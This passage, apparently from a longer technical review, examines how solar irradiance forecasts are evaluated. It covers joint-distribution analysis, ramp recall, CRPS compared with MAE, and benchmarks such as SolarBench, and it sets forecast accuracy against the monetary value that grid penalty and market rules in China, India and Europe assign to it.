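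In 1987 the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler proposed studying the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, which records how often each forecast value occurs together with each observed value. It contains everything about the quality of a set of forecasts except the order in which they came. Murphy and Winkler split it in two ways:

$$p(f,y) = p(y \mid f)\,p(f) = p(f \mid y)\,p(y)$$

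The first product sorts the cases by forecast and shows, for example, what was observed when the forecast was 400 W/m². Forecasts of 400 W/m² are calibrated if those observations also average 400 W/m². The second product sorts the cases by observation and shows what the forecasts were when 400 W/m² was observed.

Take again the season of mornings that bring either 800 or 240 W/m², with mean forecasts of 744 W/m² on two thirds of mornings and 408 W/m² on the rest. The joint distribution is:

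| | Observed 800 W/m² | Observed 240 W/m² | Average observation (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 744 W/m² | 60% | 7% | 744 |
| Forecast 408 W/m² | 10% | 23% | 408 |
| Average forecast (W/m²) | 696 | 483 | |

The last column shows that the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. In the bottom row, forecasts are 104 W/m² too low on clear mornings and 243 W/m² too high on cloudy ones only because nobody could have known which mornings would turn out clear. Sorting by outcome makes even the best possible forecasts look too cautious, so a breakdown of errors is easier to interpret if it groups forecasts only by what the forecaster knew in advance.

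Sorting by forecast also splits the MSE into three parts:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{Var}(y) + E\left[(f - E[y \mid f])^2\right] - \text{Var}\left(E[y \mid f]\right)$$

The first part is the variance of the weather, the second is the calibration error, and the third measures how well the forecasts separate sunny cases from cloudy ones. For the mean forecasts the parts are 65,856, zero and 25,088, which give an RMSE of 202 W/m². The median forecasts of 800 and 240 W/m² divide the mornings into the same two groups, so the third part doesn't change, but their calibration error of 11,499 raises the RMSE to 229 W/m². The whole difference in RMSE comes from the values the two forecasters assign to the groups.

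The joint distribution of forecasts and observations is large. Dividing each into ten bands gives 100 cells, and each lead time and season needs its own table. The joint distribution also doesn't rank forecasts, because one model can be better in some cells and worse in others. Benchmarks therefore usually report a few summaries of it.

### A forecast of permanently clear sky

A forecast that contains information about clouds can have a similar RMSE to one that contains none. *SolarSeer* (Bai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to turn six hours of satellite images into a 24-hour forecast of cloud cover and irradiance for the contiguous United States. The paper compares this network with the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), the US weather agency's hourly updated model with a 3 km grid. It also compares both with clear-sky irradiance, which serves as a forecast of no clouds.

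HRRR was far better than the clear-sky forecast when both were scored against a gridded reconstruction of past weather. But against measurements at 1,800 weather stations, its RMSE and MAE were only slightly lower than the clear-sky forecast's. Bai and colleagues suggest that irradiance behaves differently in the gridded data and at the stations.

The double penalty probably contributes too. HRRR tends to forecast cloud cover near 0% or 100%, and clouds it puts in the wrong place add to the error at a station. Suppose the clear-sky index at a sunny site has a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Always forecasting an index of 1 gives an RMSE of $\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.25^2}$, or 0.29. A forecast with the observed mean and standard deviation and a correlation of 0.4 with the observed index has an RMSE of 0.27, only 6% lower. If the correlation were below 0.32, its RMSE would be higher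 than that of the constant forecast. The joint distribution of forecasts and observations distinguishes the two forecasts because the constant one never varies.

SolarSeer had a lower RMSE than HRRR at 1,778 of the stations, and the average reduction was 15%. The comparison didn't include climatology of the clear-sky index, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from better prediction of clouds. At the sunny site above, always forecasting 85% of the clear-sky irradiance would have an RMSE 14% lower than always forecasting 100% of it, though neither forecast uses any information about the day's weather.

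Bai and colleagues also scored the change in irradiance from one hour to the next, to test whether SolarSeer captures fluctuations. SolarSeer's RMSE for these changes was 17% lower than HRRR's at the stations. But this score also penalizes a change forecast for the wrong hour twice, so a smoother forecast can have a lower RMSE without anticipating more of the fluctuations.

### Errors by type of sky

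The simplest use of the joint distribution is to report errors separately for clear, broken and overcast skies. Suppose a model has the same RMSE under each type of sky at two sites, but the sites have different weather:

| Sky | RMSE (W/m²) | Share of hours, coastal site | Share of hours, desert site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20 | 60% | 90% |
| Broken cloud | 180 | 25% | 8% |
| Overcast | 60 | 15% | 2% |
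| All hours | | RMSE 94 W/m² | RMSE 55 W/m² |

The model is equally good at both sites, and the overall RMSE differs only because broken cloud is rarer in the desert. Broken cloud produces 91% of the squared error on the coast and 86% in the desert, so the overall RMSE reflects very little of the error under other skies.

Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby (2022), in *Omnivision forecasting*, gave another reason for scoring each sky condition separately. Sharp changes in irradiance are rare, so a model's errors on them can be hidden in the average by the many small errors from quiet periods. They therefore gave separate scores for five clear, five broken-cloud and five overcast days, and reported the error that only 5% of forecasts exceeded.

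There is no agreed way to classify sky conditions. *FarSky* sorts them into mostly clear, scattered cloud and mostly overcast, based on the strength and variability of the direct beam. Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul divided their test cases into thirds by the clear-sky index at the moment of the forecast. Their top third, labelled "clear", has an index above 1.06. It includes many cases near sunrise and sunset, when the clear-sky model is unreliable, and the sun was below 20° in 47% of its cases. This may be why their model's RMSE was almost the same in all three groups, at 102, 105 and 106 W/m².

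For SolarBench, Nie and colleagues labelled up to 1,000 test cases per site by eye as clear, thin cloud, thick cloud or patchy cloud, using only the images from the 15 minutes before the forecast. Because the labels don't depend on what happened next, grouping cases by them doesn't make calibrated forecasts look biased. Smart persistence generally had its largest errors under patchy cloud and its smallest under clear skies and thin cloud. Nottingham was an exception, with lower errors under patchy cloud and higher ones under thick cloud. Labelling by hand takes a lot of work, and two people might disagree on whether to label a sky thick or patchy cloud.

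### SolarBench

SolarBench, published in September 2026, tests the same models under the same rules at 11 sites in seven countries, from Queensland to Nottingham. Nine sites provide irradiance measurements and two provide solar panel output. The main comparison reports results for eight of the irradiance sites, with forecasts 10, 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes ahead.

Nie and colleagues compared smart persistence with four neural networks, all trained on squared error. The smallest, a multilayer perceptron, uses only recent irradiance measurements. SUNSET, a convolutional network, adds sky photographs. OmniVision, adapted from Paletta and colleagues' model, also uses satellite images. The fourth, a vision transformer, divides the photographs into patches and learns which patches and measurements to combine.

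The networks that used images generally had a median RMSE across the sites 10% to 20% lower than that of smart persistence. But their ramp recall, the share of observed ramps that they forecast correctly, was often below 5%. The table shows medians over the eight sites for forecasts one hour ahead, calculated from each site's published results.

| Model | RMSE skill (%) | Ramp recall (%) | Sites where recall beat smart persistence |
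|---|---|---|---|
| Smart persistence | 0 | 6 | – |
| Multilayer perceptron | −21 | 3 | 0 of 8 |
| SUNSET | 12 | 2 | 2 of 8 |
| OmniVision | 5 | 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Vision transformer | 14 | 1 | 1 of 8 |

The vision transformer has the best RMSE and the worst recall. In Nottingham, it lowered the RMSE by 14% but detected no ramps.

The networks also compare less favourably with smart persistence on MAE than on RMSE. In forecasts ten minutes ahead, at every site at least one network had a lower RMSE than smart persistence, but smart persistence had the lowest MAE of all five models at four of the eight sites. One would expect this of networks trained on squared error.

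SolarBench also supports using smart persistence as a reference for comparing sites. One hour ahead, the RMSE of smart persistence divided by the root mean square of the irradiance ranged from 0.19 in Nottingham to 0.38 in Akwatia, Ghana. Across sites, the correlation between this ratio and the neural networks' errors was typically above 0.85. A common index of how much irradiance fluctuates was only weakly and inconsistently related to those errors.

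### The definition of ramp recall

Let $y_i$ be the observed irradiance in one five-minute interval, $k_i$ its clear-sky index, and $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{k}_i$ the forecasts of the two. An observed ramp is any interval in which the index differs by more than 0.1 from the interval before:

$$|k_i - k_{i-1}| > 0.1$$

Nie and colleagues leave out times when the sun is below 10°. A model catches the ramp if its forecasts meet three conditions:

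1. The forecast index changes by more than 0.1 over the same five minutes.
2. It changes in the same direction as the observed index.
3. The forecast change in irradiance is within 30% of the observed change:

$$|(\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_{i-1}) - (y_i - y_{i-1})| \le 0.3\,|y_i - y_{i-1}|$$

Ramp recall is the number of ramps caught divided by the number observed. To catch a 320 W/m² drop in irradiance between 12:00 and 12:05, the forecast must drop by between 224 and 416 W/m² over the same five minutes. A forecast that shows the same drop five minutes late counts as a miss.

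This is very hard for a mean forecast. If a given drop has probability $p$ of happening in a given five minutes, and otherwise nothing changes, the mean forecast drops by $p$ times the full amount. It therefore meets the third condition only if $p$ is at least 0.7, so a model with the lowest possible RMSE would catch only ramps that had at least a 70% chance of happening. The networks have low recall partly because the exact timing of ramps is hard to predict an hour ahead. Nie and colleagues also suggest that training on average errors neglects ramps because ramps are rare.

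Smart persistence catches ramps for a different reason. Its forecast for 12:00, made an hour ahead, uses the index at 11:00, and its forecast for 12:05 uses the index at 11:05. Every ramp in the forecast series is therefore a real ramp moved one hour later, and it counts as a hit if a similar ramp happens to occur then. Nie and colleagues attribute its better recall to carrying past fluctuations forward, not to anticipating clouds.

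Luck explains much of this recall. Ramps made up about 10% to 24% of the test cases, depending on the site. A forecast that predicted ramps as often as they occurred but at random times, half of them upwards, would get the direction right for 5% to 12% of observed ramps, and both direction and size right for fewer. The 6% in the table is close to that. Ramps also cluster in spells of patchy cloud, which makes lucky matches more likely.

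Some of the figures also depend on very few events. In Hong Kong, smart persistence had a recall of 19.2% at 90 minutes ahead, by far its best result. The other models had recalls there of 11.5%, 7.7%, 3.8% and 0%. All five figures are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the test contained only 26 ramps and that smart persistence caught five of them.

### False alarms and delayed copies

Recall doesn't count false alarms. A model that forecast large swings all day would catch more ramps than one that forecast them only when they were likely, and a battery operator who trusted it would charge and discharge for nothing. Precision is the share of forecast ramps that really occurred, and the F1-score combines the two:

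$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*FarSky*, a study of forecasts up to 30 minutes ahead in southern Spain, reports F1-scores above 60% for its diffusion model. These scores can't be compared with the recalls of a few percent in SolarBench, because *FarSky* counts a change of more than 0.14 in the clear-sky index as a ramp and accepts timing errors of up to three minutes.

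The two studies also evaluate smart persistence differently. The Spanish study looks for ramps within each forecast for the next half hour. Smart persistence keeps the clear-sky index constant over that half hour, so it never forecasts a ramp and would have a recall of zero. SolarBench instead joins forecasts made at different times, and smart persistence is often the best model under that method.

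Like RMSE, an F1-score should be compared with that of a reference forecast. If a ramp occurs within the allowed time in a share $b$ of all cases, a model that always forecasts a ramp has a recall of 100%, a precision of $b$ and an F1-score of $2b/(1+b)$. That is 33% if $b$ is 0.2 and 57% if it is 0.4. Allowing a timing error of three minutes either way raises $b$, and so does leaving out days of nearly unbroken sunshine, as in the Spanish study's dataset.

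The results also depend on the rule for turning several forecasts into one warning. The diffusion model makes four forecasts each time, and the study counts a ramp as forecast if at least one of them contains it. If each forecast independently had a 10% chance of showing a false ramp, at least one of the four would show one 34% of the time. This rule raises recall and lowers precision, so an operator for whom false alarms are expensive would choose a stricter one.

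Scores for predicted images of the sky have similar faults. Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul used one score that measures how similar two images look and another based on the squared error of the pixels, but neither shows whether the clouds are in the right place. Repeating the last photograph unchanged beat every forecast on the first score, with 0.043 against 0.058 for their own model (lower is better). Networks that blurred the clouds into a smooth gradient did best on the second.

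### A point forecast against a distribution

SUNSET had a lower RMSE than the diffusion model of Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul but a worse CRPS. Their study, published in October 2026, compared the diffusion model with twelve other configurations, including SUNSET, on 1,998 cases from 40 days near Paris. The diffusion model generates future sky images and the clear-sky index together. Each forecast consists of ten possible outcomes, and their average is the point forecast. SUNSET gives a single number, so its CRPS equals its MAE.

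| Model | RMSE (W/m²) | CRPS (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Smart persistence | 127.4 | 56.1 |
| SUNSET | 97.6 | 52.7 |
| Diffusion model without predicted images | 113.8 | 43.8 |
| Full diffusion model | 104.1 | 36.9 |

The diffusion model's CRPS is 30% lower than SUNSET's, but much of that gap would arise even if both forecasts were based on equally good information about the clouds.

To see how large, let $X$ and $Y$ be two independent draws from a correct predictive distribution with median $m$. The expected CRPS of the distribution is half the average distance between the draws, $\tfrac{1}{2}E|X-Y|$. The MAE of the median is $E|Y-m|$. Going from $X$ to $Y$ by way of $m$ can't be shorter than going directly, so $E|X-Y|$ is at most twice the MAE. No fixed point is closer to $Y$ on average than the median is, so $E|X-Y|$ is at least the MAE. Therefore

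$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{MAE} \le \text{CRPS} \le \text{MAE}$$

A forecaster who publishes the whole distribution instead of its median can lower the expected CRPS by up to half without any new information. For a Gaussian distribution the reduction is 29%, which would lower SUNSET's CRPS from 52.7 to about 37 W/m², almost exactly the diffusion model's score. Irradiance errors aren't Gaussian, so this estimate is rough, but it means that the CRPS result alone doesn't show which model predicts the clouds better.

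In the same study, Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul found a similar result when they trained a version of their model that uses only past images and predicts no future ones. Its RMSE was 16 W/m² worse than SUNSET's, but its CRPS was 9 W/m² better. They acknowledge that part of their model's lead comes from comparing its distribution with SUNSET's single number. The version without predicted images led SUNSET by 0.16 in CRPS skill over smart persistence, and using predicted images added another 0.11. The second gain is better evidence for their method because both versions forecast distributions. Using predicted images also lowered the RMSE by about 9 W/m².

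A fairer test would give SUNSET a distribution too. *FarSky* does this for its deterministic competitor by collecting the competitor's past errors for each lead time and type of sky and adding their spread to each new forecast. The diffusion model in that study still had the best overall results on both kinds of score. Another fair test would compare the MAE of the diffusion model's median with SUNSET's 52.7 W/m².

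SUNSET's RMSE is lower partly because it uses measured irradiance. When Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul added such measurements to their model, its RMSE fell by 4.8 W/m² in one pair of training runs and by 7.1 W/m² in another, but remained 4 to 6 W/m² higher than SUNSET's. Their main result did not depend on the training year, since retraining both models on data from 2021 and 2022 changed neither RMSE by more than 2 W/m².

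A low CRPS doesn't guarantee reliable probabilities. The diffusion model's 90% intervals contained only 63% of the observations in quiet cases and 61% in cases with ramps. Part of the shortfall comes from using only ten forecasts. If the forecasts and the observation all come from the same distribution, the observation is equally likely to take any of the 11 ranks, so it falls within the range of the forecasts 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time. The model's coverage was about 20 percentage points below that.

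The intervals were still informative. Their average width was 87 W/m² in quiet cases and 417 W/m² in cases with ramps, and interval width had a correlation of 0.85 with the size of the largest change. An operator could use the width as a warning, which a single number can't provide, but would need to widen the intervals before relying on the stated 90%.

### Neighbourhood scores for maps

Accepting a ramp that comes three minutes late is a simple way to reduce the double penalty. For maps of rain or cloud, forecasters do something similar with neighbourhood scores. They choose a threshold, such as 1 mm of rain, and calculate the fraction of grid points above it in a square around each point, for both the forecast and the observations. Then they compare the fractions. A shower forecast 10 km from its true position still gets credit if the squares are large enough.

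The most widely used is the Fractions Skill Score. With forecast fractions $f$ and observed fractions $x$, it is

$$\text{FSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum (f-x)^2}{\sum f^2 + \sum x^2}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. The newer Brier Divergence Skill Score has the same numerator but divides by the squared error of a reference such as climatology.

Antonio (2026) found that when forecasts are not perfectly correlated with the observations, both the Brier Divergence Skill Score and the Fractions Skill Score can favour forecasts that are too uniform. For example, suppose the observed fractions have a standard deviation equal to their mean, and the forecast has the right mean and a correlation of 0.5. The Brier Divergence Skill Score, like ordinary squared error, is then best when the forecast fractions vary 50% as much as the observed ones, while the Fractions Skill Score is best at 65%. The Fractions Skill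 Score also penalises realistic variation less. Going from 65% to full variation lowers it by only 0.02, whereas going from 50% to full variation lowers the Brier Divergence Skill Score by 0.125 if the reference is an uncorrelated forecast with the right mean and spread.

The Fractions Skill Score is also flawed, because its denominator contains the forecast. In the same example, with realistic variation, the score is highest when the forecast rain area is 30% too large. Antonio therefore recommends defining the threshold as a percentile, such as the wettest 5% of points in each map, so that forecast and observation always cover the same area. This removes the incentive to forecast too large an area but also hides real errors in the amount of rain. For users who care about those errors, Antonio recommends the Brier Divergence Skill Score.

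Some scores avoid rewarding uniform forecasts by assessing the mean, the variation and the correlation separately. The Kling–Gupta efficiency, which comes from river forecasting, falls whenever the ratio of the forecast's standard deviation to that of the observations moves away from 1, so shrinking a forecast's variation below that of the observations can't improve it. Antonio considers such scores promising but harder to interpret and little explored for weather. Increasing the variation of a blurred forecast can also improve these scores without adding information.

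## Grid penalties and market value

The scores in the previous sections compare forecasts with observations, but the owner of a solar plant also wants to know how much money a forecast earns or saves. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished quality, which is how well forecasts match observations, from value, which is the benefit people get by using forecasts to make decisions. Value therefore depends on the user as well as the forecast. Kleissl and Yang, in *A Concise Overview on State-of-the-Art Solar Resourcing and Forecasting*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing decisions.

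### The two-outcome hour with prices

In the earlier example, an hour has a 70% chance of 800 W/m² and a 30% chance of 240 W/m², and a plant produces 8 MW in sunshine and 2.4 MW under cloud. The day before, the owner must submit an expected output and sells that amount at €50 per MWh. If the plant produces less, the owner buys the missing energy at €80 and loses €30 per MWh. If it produces more, the owner sells the surplus at €40 and loses €10 per MWh compared with selling it in advance.

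The table shows the average loss compared with a perfect forecast. The middle column changes the shortfall cost to €10, and the last column uses a cost that grows with the square of the error.

| Submitted output | Shortfall €30, surplus €10 per MWh | Both €10 per MWh | €5 × (error in MWh)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 MW (240 W/m²) | €39 | €39 | €110 |
| 6.32 MW (632 W/m², the mean) | €47 | €24 | €33 |
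| 8 MW (800 W/m², the median) | €50 | €17 | €47 |

The cheapest submission is 2.4 MW when a shortfall costs three times as much as a surplus, and 8 MW when they cost the same. Submitting the mean gives the lowest RMSE, but it is cheapest only in the last column.

### Linear costs and quantiles

Let $a$ be the cost of each MWh of shortfall, $b$ the cost of each MWh of surplus, $f$ the submitted output and $Y$ the actual output. The expected cost is

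$$C(f) = a\,E[\max(f-Y,0)] + b\,E[\max(Y-f,0)]$$

Raising $f$ slightly adds $a$ per MWh in the cases where output falls short and saves $b$ per MWh in the others, so

$$\frac{dC}{df} = a\,P(Y<f) - b\,P(Y>f)$$

This is zero when

$$P(Y<f) = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

The best submission is therefore a quantile of the predictive distribution. If a shortfall and a surplus cost the same, it is the median. If a shortfall costs three times as much, it is the 25th percentile, which is the cloudy output of 2.4 MW because cloud has a 30% chance.

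In the two-outcome hour, the cheapest submission changes from 8 to 2.4 MW when a shortfall costs more than 7/3 times as much as a surplus. At that ratio, every submission from 2.4 to 8 MW has the same expected cost, so submitting the mean never costs less than the better of 2.4 and 8 MW. If output can take any value in a range, the mean is the cheapest submission at some ratio of shortfall cost to surplus cost, but that ratio changes with the weather.

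A forecast can also improve without gaining value. Suppose the forecaster learns to tell mornings with an 80% chance of clear sky from mornings with a 60% chance, and the two kinds are equally common. The mean forecasts become 6.88 and 5.76 MW, and their RMSE falls from 2.57 to 2.50 MW. An owner for whom shortfalls and surpluses cost the same still submits 8 MW every morning, because clear sky is more likely than not, and loses as much as before. If a shortfall costs three times as much as a surplus, the owner submits 8 MW on the clearer mornings and 2.4 MW on the others, and the average loss falls from €39 to €34. This is one reason the relation between quality and value is not linear, as Murphy also pointed out.

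When plant owners submit quantiles separately, the grid operator gets deliberately low forecasts and has to correct them before planning. If the two distant plants from the earlier example each submit 2.4 MW, the forecasts total 4.8 MW, although the plants' combined output averages 12.64 MW. If the owners instead jointly submit the 25th percentile of their combined output, 10.4 MW, their total expected loss falls from €78 to €43.

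### When the mean is the cheapest forecast

The mean is the best submission when the cost grows with the square of the error and is the same for over- and under-forecasts. This can happen when each extra MWh of balancing energy costs more than the one before. If the price starts at zero and rises by €10 with each MWh, an error of $e$ MWh costs €$5e^2$, as in the last column of the table.

A single small plant hardly affects the balancing price, so the cost of its forecast errors is usually closer to linear than quadratic. The grid operator has to pay for the error in total output, which can be large enough to require more expensive reserves. Squared error therefore suits the operator better than the plant owner, but only if a surplus is as expensive to handle as a shortfall.

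Some markets use one price for both. If the owner sells the submitted output at a price $p$ and settles the difference at a price $q$, the expected revenue is

$$p f + E[q\,(Y-f)] = (p - E[q])\,f + E[qY]$$

Under a single imbalance price, a plant owner's submission doesn't affect average revenue when the price of power sold in advance equals the imbalance price on average. When the two differ on average, the owner earns most by submitting either zero or full capacity, whatever the weather forecast is. Great Britain has used a single imbalance price since 2015. Owners there still need forecasts to limit their risk, but a lower RMSE in the submission doesn't raise their average revenue.

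### Penalty rules in China

Chinese grid operators fine solar plants for poor forecasts. Mayer and Yang count four penalty schemes in the country's regional grids and conclude that each calls for a different kind of point forecast.

Inner Mongolia's dispatch rules, *内蒙古自治区光伏发电站调度管理办法* (2017), require each plant to submit 96 forecasts by noon, one for every 15 minutes of the next day. If the accuracy for the day is below 85%, the fine is the value, at the plant's usual tariff, of

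$$(85\% - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{capacity} \times 1\ \text{hour}$$

For forecasts four hours ahead, the required accuracy is 90%. Periods when the grid operator limits the plant's output don't count.

The fine probably depends on RMSE. The accuracy calculation uses the actual power, the forecast power, the plant's capacity and the number of samples, which are the quantities in the usual Chinese definition. That definition is 1 minus the RMSE as a fraction of capacity, so a 10 MW plant with an RMSE of 20% of capacity would have an accuracy of 80% and pay for 0.5 MWh. If the 20% is for daytime only and the calculation also includes an equal number of night hours with no error, the RMSE falls to 14.1% and the plant pays nothing.

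Even a fine based on RMSE doesn't always reward the mean. Suppose a 10 MW plant has a 70% chance of producing 8 MW all day and a 30% chance of producing 2.4 MW all day. The error is constant within each day, so the day's RMSE equals its absolute error. Without the 15% allowance, the submission with the lowest expected fine would be the median, 8 MW. With the allowance, it is 6.5 MW, because submitting 1.5 MW too little on clear days incurs no fine and reduces the fine on cloudy days. The mean is close to this, at 6.32 MW. If the chance of cloud were 45%, the mean would fall to 5.48 MW, but the cheapest submission would still be 6.5 MW. When errors vary independently over many periods of the day, the daily RMSE changes less from day to day, and the mean becomes a better choice.

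Inner Mongolia also applies a pass rate, the share of forecasts that count as acceptable, which must reach 80% a day ahead and 85% four hours ahead. According to Li, Li and colleagues in *An optimal energy storage system sizing determination*, Jiangsu province grades its plants on a monthly pass rate, also in 15-minute steps. A pass rate counts a narrow miss the same as a very large one, so the best forecast for it is the value with the most probability within the tolerance on either side.

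*Combination of Physics Based Simulation and Machine Learning for PV Power* describes a plant of over 800 MW in Qinghai province that may feed in power only according to its forecasts. If the forecast is too low, the grid operator may refuse the extra power, and the plant loses the sale. If output is far below the forecast, the owner may have to pay a fine. When the lost sales cost more than the fines, the owner should submit a forecast above the median, the opposite of the €30 and €10 example.

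Shaanxi province has a one-sided charge on electricity contracts, which are separate from power forecasts. Under the trial rules, 陕西省发展和改革委员会's *陕西电力市场合同电量偏差考核实施细则（试行）*, generators pay 0.03 yuan per kWh for any shortfall beyond 5% of the contracted amount and no penalty for a surplus. A generator that contracts for 1,000 MWh and delivers 900 MWh pays 1,500 yuan for the 50 MWh beyond the 5% allowance. Alone, this charge would favour the smallest possible contract, but a generator also wants the income from a larger one.

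### India's bands

India's central electricity regulator introduced a different rule in 2015, which it has since revised. It divides the error in each 15-minute period by the plant's available capacity. Errors up to 15% carry no penalty. Beyond that, for shortfalls and surpluses alike, the owner loses 10% of the tariff on the part of the error between 15% and 25%, 20% on the part between 25% and 35%, and 30% on the rest.

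The rule doesn't use RMSE, but the rising rates make it resemble a squared cost. For the two-outcome hour and a capacity of 10 MW, the expected penalties are:

| Submitted output | Expected penalty, as MWh sold at the full tariff |
|---|---|
| 2.4 MW | 0.65 |
| 5.9 MW (cheapest) | 0.13 |
| 6.32 MW (mean) | 0.14 |
| 8 MW (median) | 0.28 |

Under this rule, submitting the mean costs nearly the least, and submitting the median costs twice as much as the mean. An owner would therefore lose little by using a model trained on squared error, even though the fine isn't calculated from RMSE.

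The rules grade different things:

| Rule | What it grades | Allowance | Based on RMSE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia, accuracy | All errors in a day | 15% a day ahead, 10% four hours ahead | Probably |
| Inner Mongolia, pass rate | Share of acceptable forecasts | 20% a day ahead, 15% four hours ahead | No |
| Jiangsu | Monthly pass rate | Set by the province | No |
| Shaanxi | Shortfall against a contract | 5% of the contract | No |
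| India, 2015 | Error in each 15 minutes | 15% of capacity | No |

### More accurate forecasts that earn less

In *Summarizing ensemble NWP forecasts for grid operators*, Yang and Kleissl (2023) tested whether a forecast made for a particular score also earns more. They used solar irradiance forecasts from ECMWF's ensemble, a set of weather forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. An ensemble gives an approximate predictive distribution, but grid operators often require a single number for each plant. Yang and Kleissl therefore summarized the ensemble with the statistic suited to each score, such as the mean for squared error, and compared the result with the best-guess forecast.

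The summaries were more accurate than the best guess under every score, but in many scenarios they earned less once Yang and Kleissl applied the grid operators' penalty schemes. A more accurate forecast could be worth less, depending on the size of error that triggers a penalty and how the operator calculates the fine.

Suppose an operator charges a fixed fine whenever the error exceeds 15% of capacity, and the 10 MW plant faces the two-outcome hour. The mean forecast of 6.32 MW minimizes RMSE, but it is wrong by 16.8% of capacity when the sky is clear and by 39.2% when it is cloudy, so the owner pays the fine every time. Forecasting the most likely value, 8 MW, gives a higher RMSE (3.07 MW against 2.57 MW), but the owner pays the fine only 30% of the time.

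Kleissl and Yang say that using the appropriate score typically reduces forecast error by a few percent. This gain may also be small compared with the effect of a trigger, since it can be less than the margin by which an error falls inside or outside the allowance.

The finding is consistent with choosing a forecast to suit the way the user will judge it, but it suggests that the score should be the user's actual penalty, including its trigger. Using that score is practical for one plant under one rule, but the resulting forecast may be poor for a plant in another region.

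### Scheduling and market revenue

A later study tested the value of solar forecasts for scheduling a whole grid. According to Newswise, the researchers first summarised an ensemble of weather forecasts into point forecasts, then calculated solar power with a physical model chain. This method beat a winning method from a 2014 energy forecasting competition on several accuracy measures. They then used the forecasts to plan the next day's generation on the IEEE 30-bus system, a small standard test network with 30 connection points, modified to include solar panels and a battery.

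Choosing the summary to match the score lowered costs for both the grid operator, which needed fewer reserves, and the plant owners, who paid smaller penalties. This result is more encouraging than Yang and Kleissl's, but the two are compatible because a forecast's value depends on the penalty scheme. The dispatch was simulated on a small network, which has fewer places to find spare power than a national grid, so the savings may not carry over to a real grid.

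A grid operator can also use the whole ensemble instead of a single number from it. von Bremen, Bents and Schyska (2024), in *ProPower*, simulated a market in which the operator chooses the cheapest plants to run while allowing for the expected cost of correcting forecast errors, estimated from a set of possible wind and solar outputs. Total costs were lower than when the operator planned with a single forecast. This result again comes from sample power systems, but the reason is general. An operator who knows that a plant will produce either 8 or 2.4 MW can prepare for both.

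*Towards Improved Understanding of the Applicability of Uncertainty Forecasts* (Bessa, Möhrlen and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the power industry and found that bidders in electricity markets still mostly used point forecasts. A common precaution was to scale the forecasts and schedule backup capacity when uncertainty was high. This avoided promising too much power but reduced revenue. In the example with costs of €30 and €10, cutting the mean forecast by 10% lowers the expected loss only from €47 to €46, while submitting the right quantile lowers it to €39.

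*Strategic PV Electricity Bidding in Spot Markets Under Forecast Uncertainty* (2025) describes a strategy for Chinese plants that uses solar forecasts, day-ahead and real-time prices, and the thresholds at which penalties start to choose the most profitable bid for each hour. The strategy earned 28.1% more than conventional bidding in one hour and 19% more in periods of peak fluctuation. These gains come from selected periods under one country's rules, so they probably overstate the gain over a year. They also come from changing the bids rather than improving the forecasts, so they don't measure the value of a lower RMSE.

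Such bids are becoming more relevant as solar plants enter these markets. Draft rules for Gansu province, 甘肃省工业和信息化厅's *甘肃电力现货市场运营实施细则*, have large renewable plants offer both a quantity and a price for every 15-minute period of the next day. The best quantity for a plant to offer then depends on expected prices as well as the weather.

Another way to estimate the cost of forecast errors is to calculate the cost of removing them. *Firm Solar Power Forecasting With Photovoltaic Overbuilding and Battery Storage*, by Gao, Yang and colleagues, does this for plants in north-eastern China that build extra panels and batteries so that their output always matches the forecast. Their electricity costs about 1.68 to 2.48 times as much as ordinary solar power. Most owners would rather pay fines than spend that much, but the figure depends heavily on battery prices. In a related calculation for plants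 that must meet a fixed generation target, Kleissl and Yang found a ratio of about 4.2 with batteries at $137 per kWh, and 1.88 with batteries at $20 per kWh and somewhat more expensive panels. Cheaper batteries therefore reduce what an owner should be willing to pay for a more accurate forecast.
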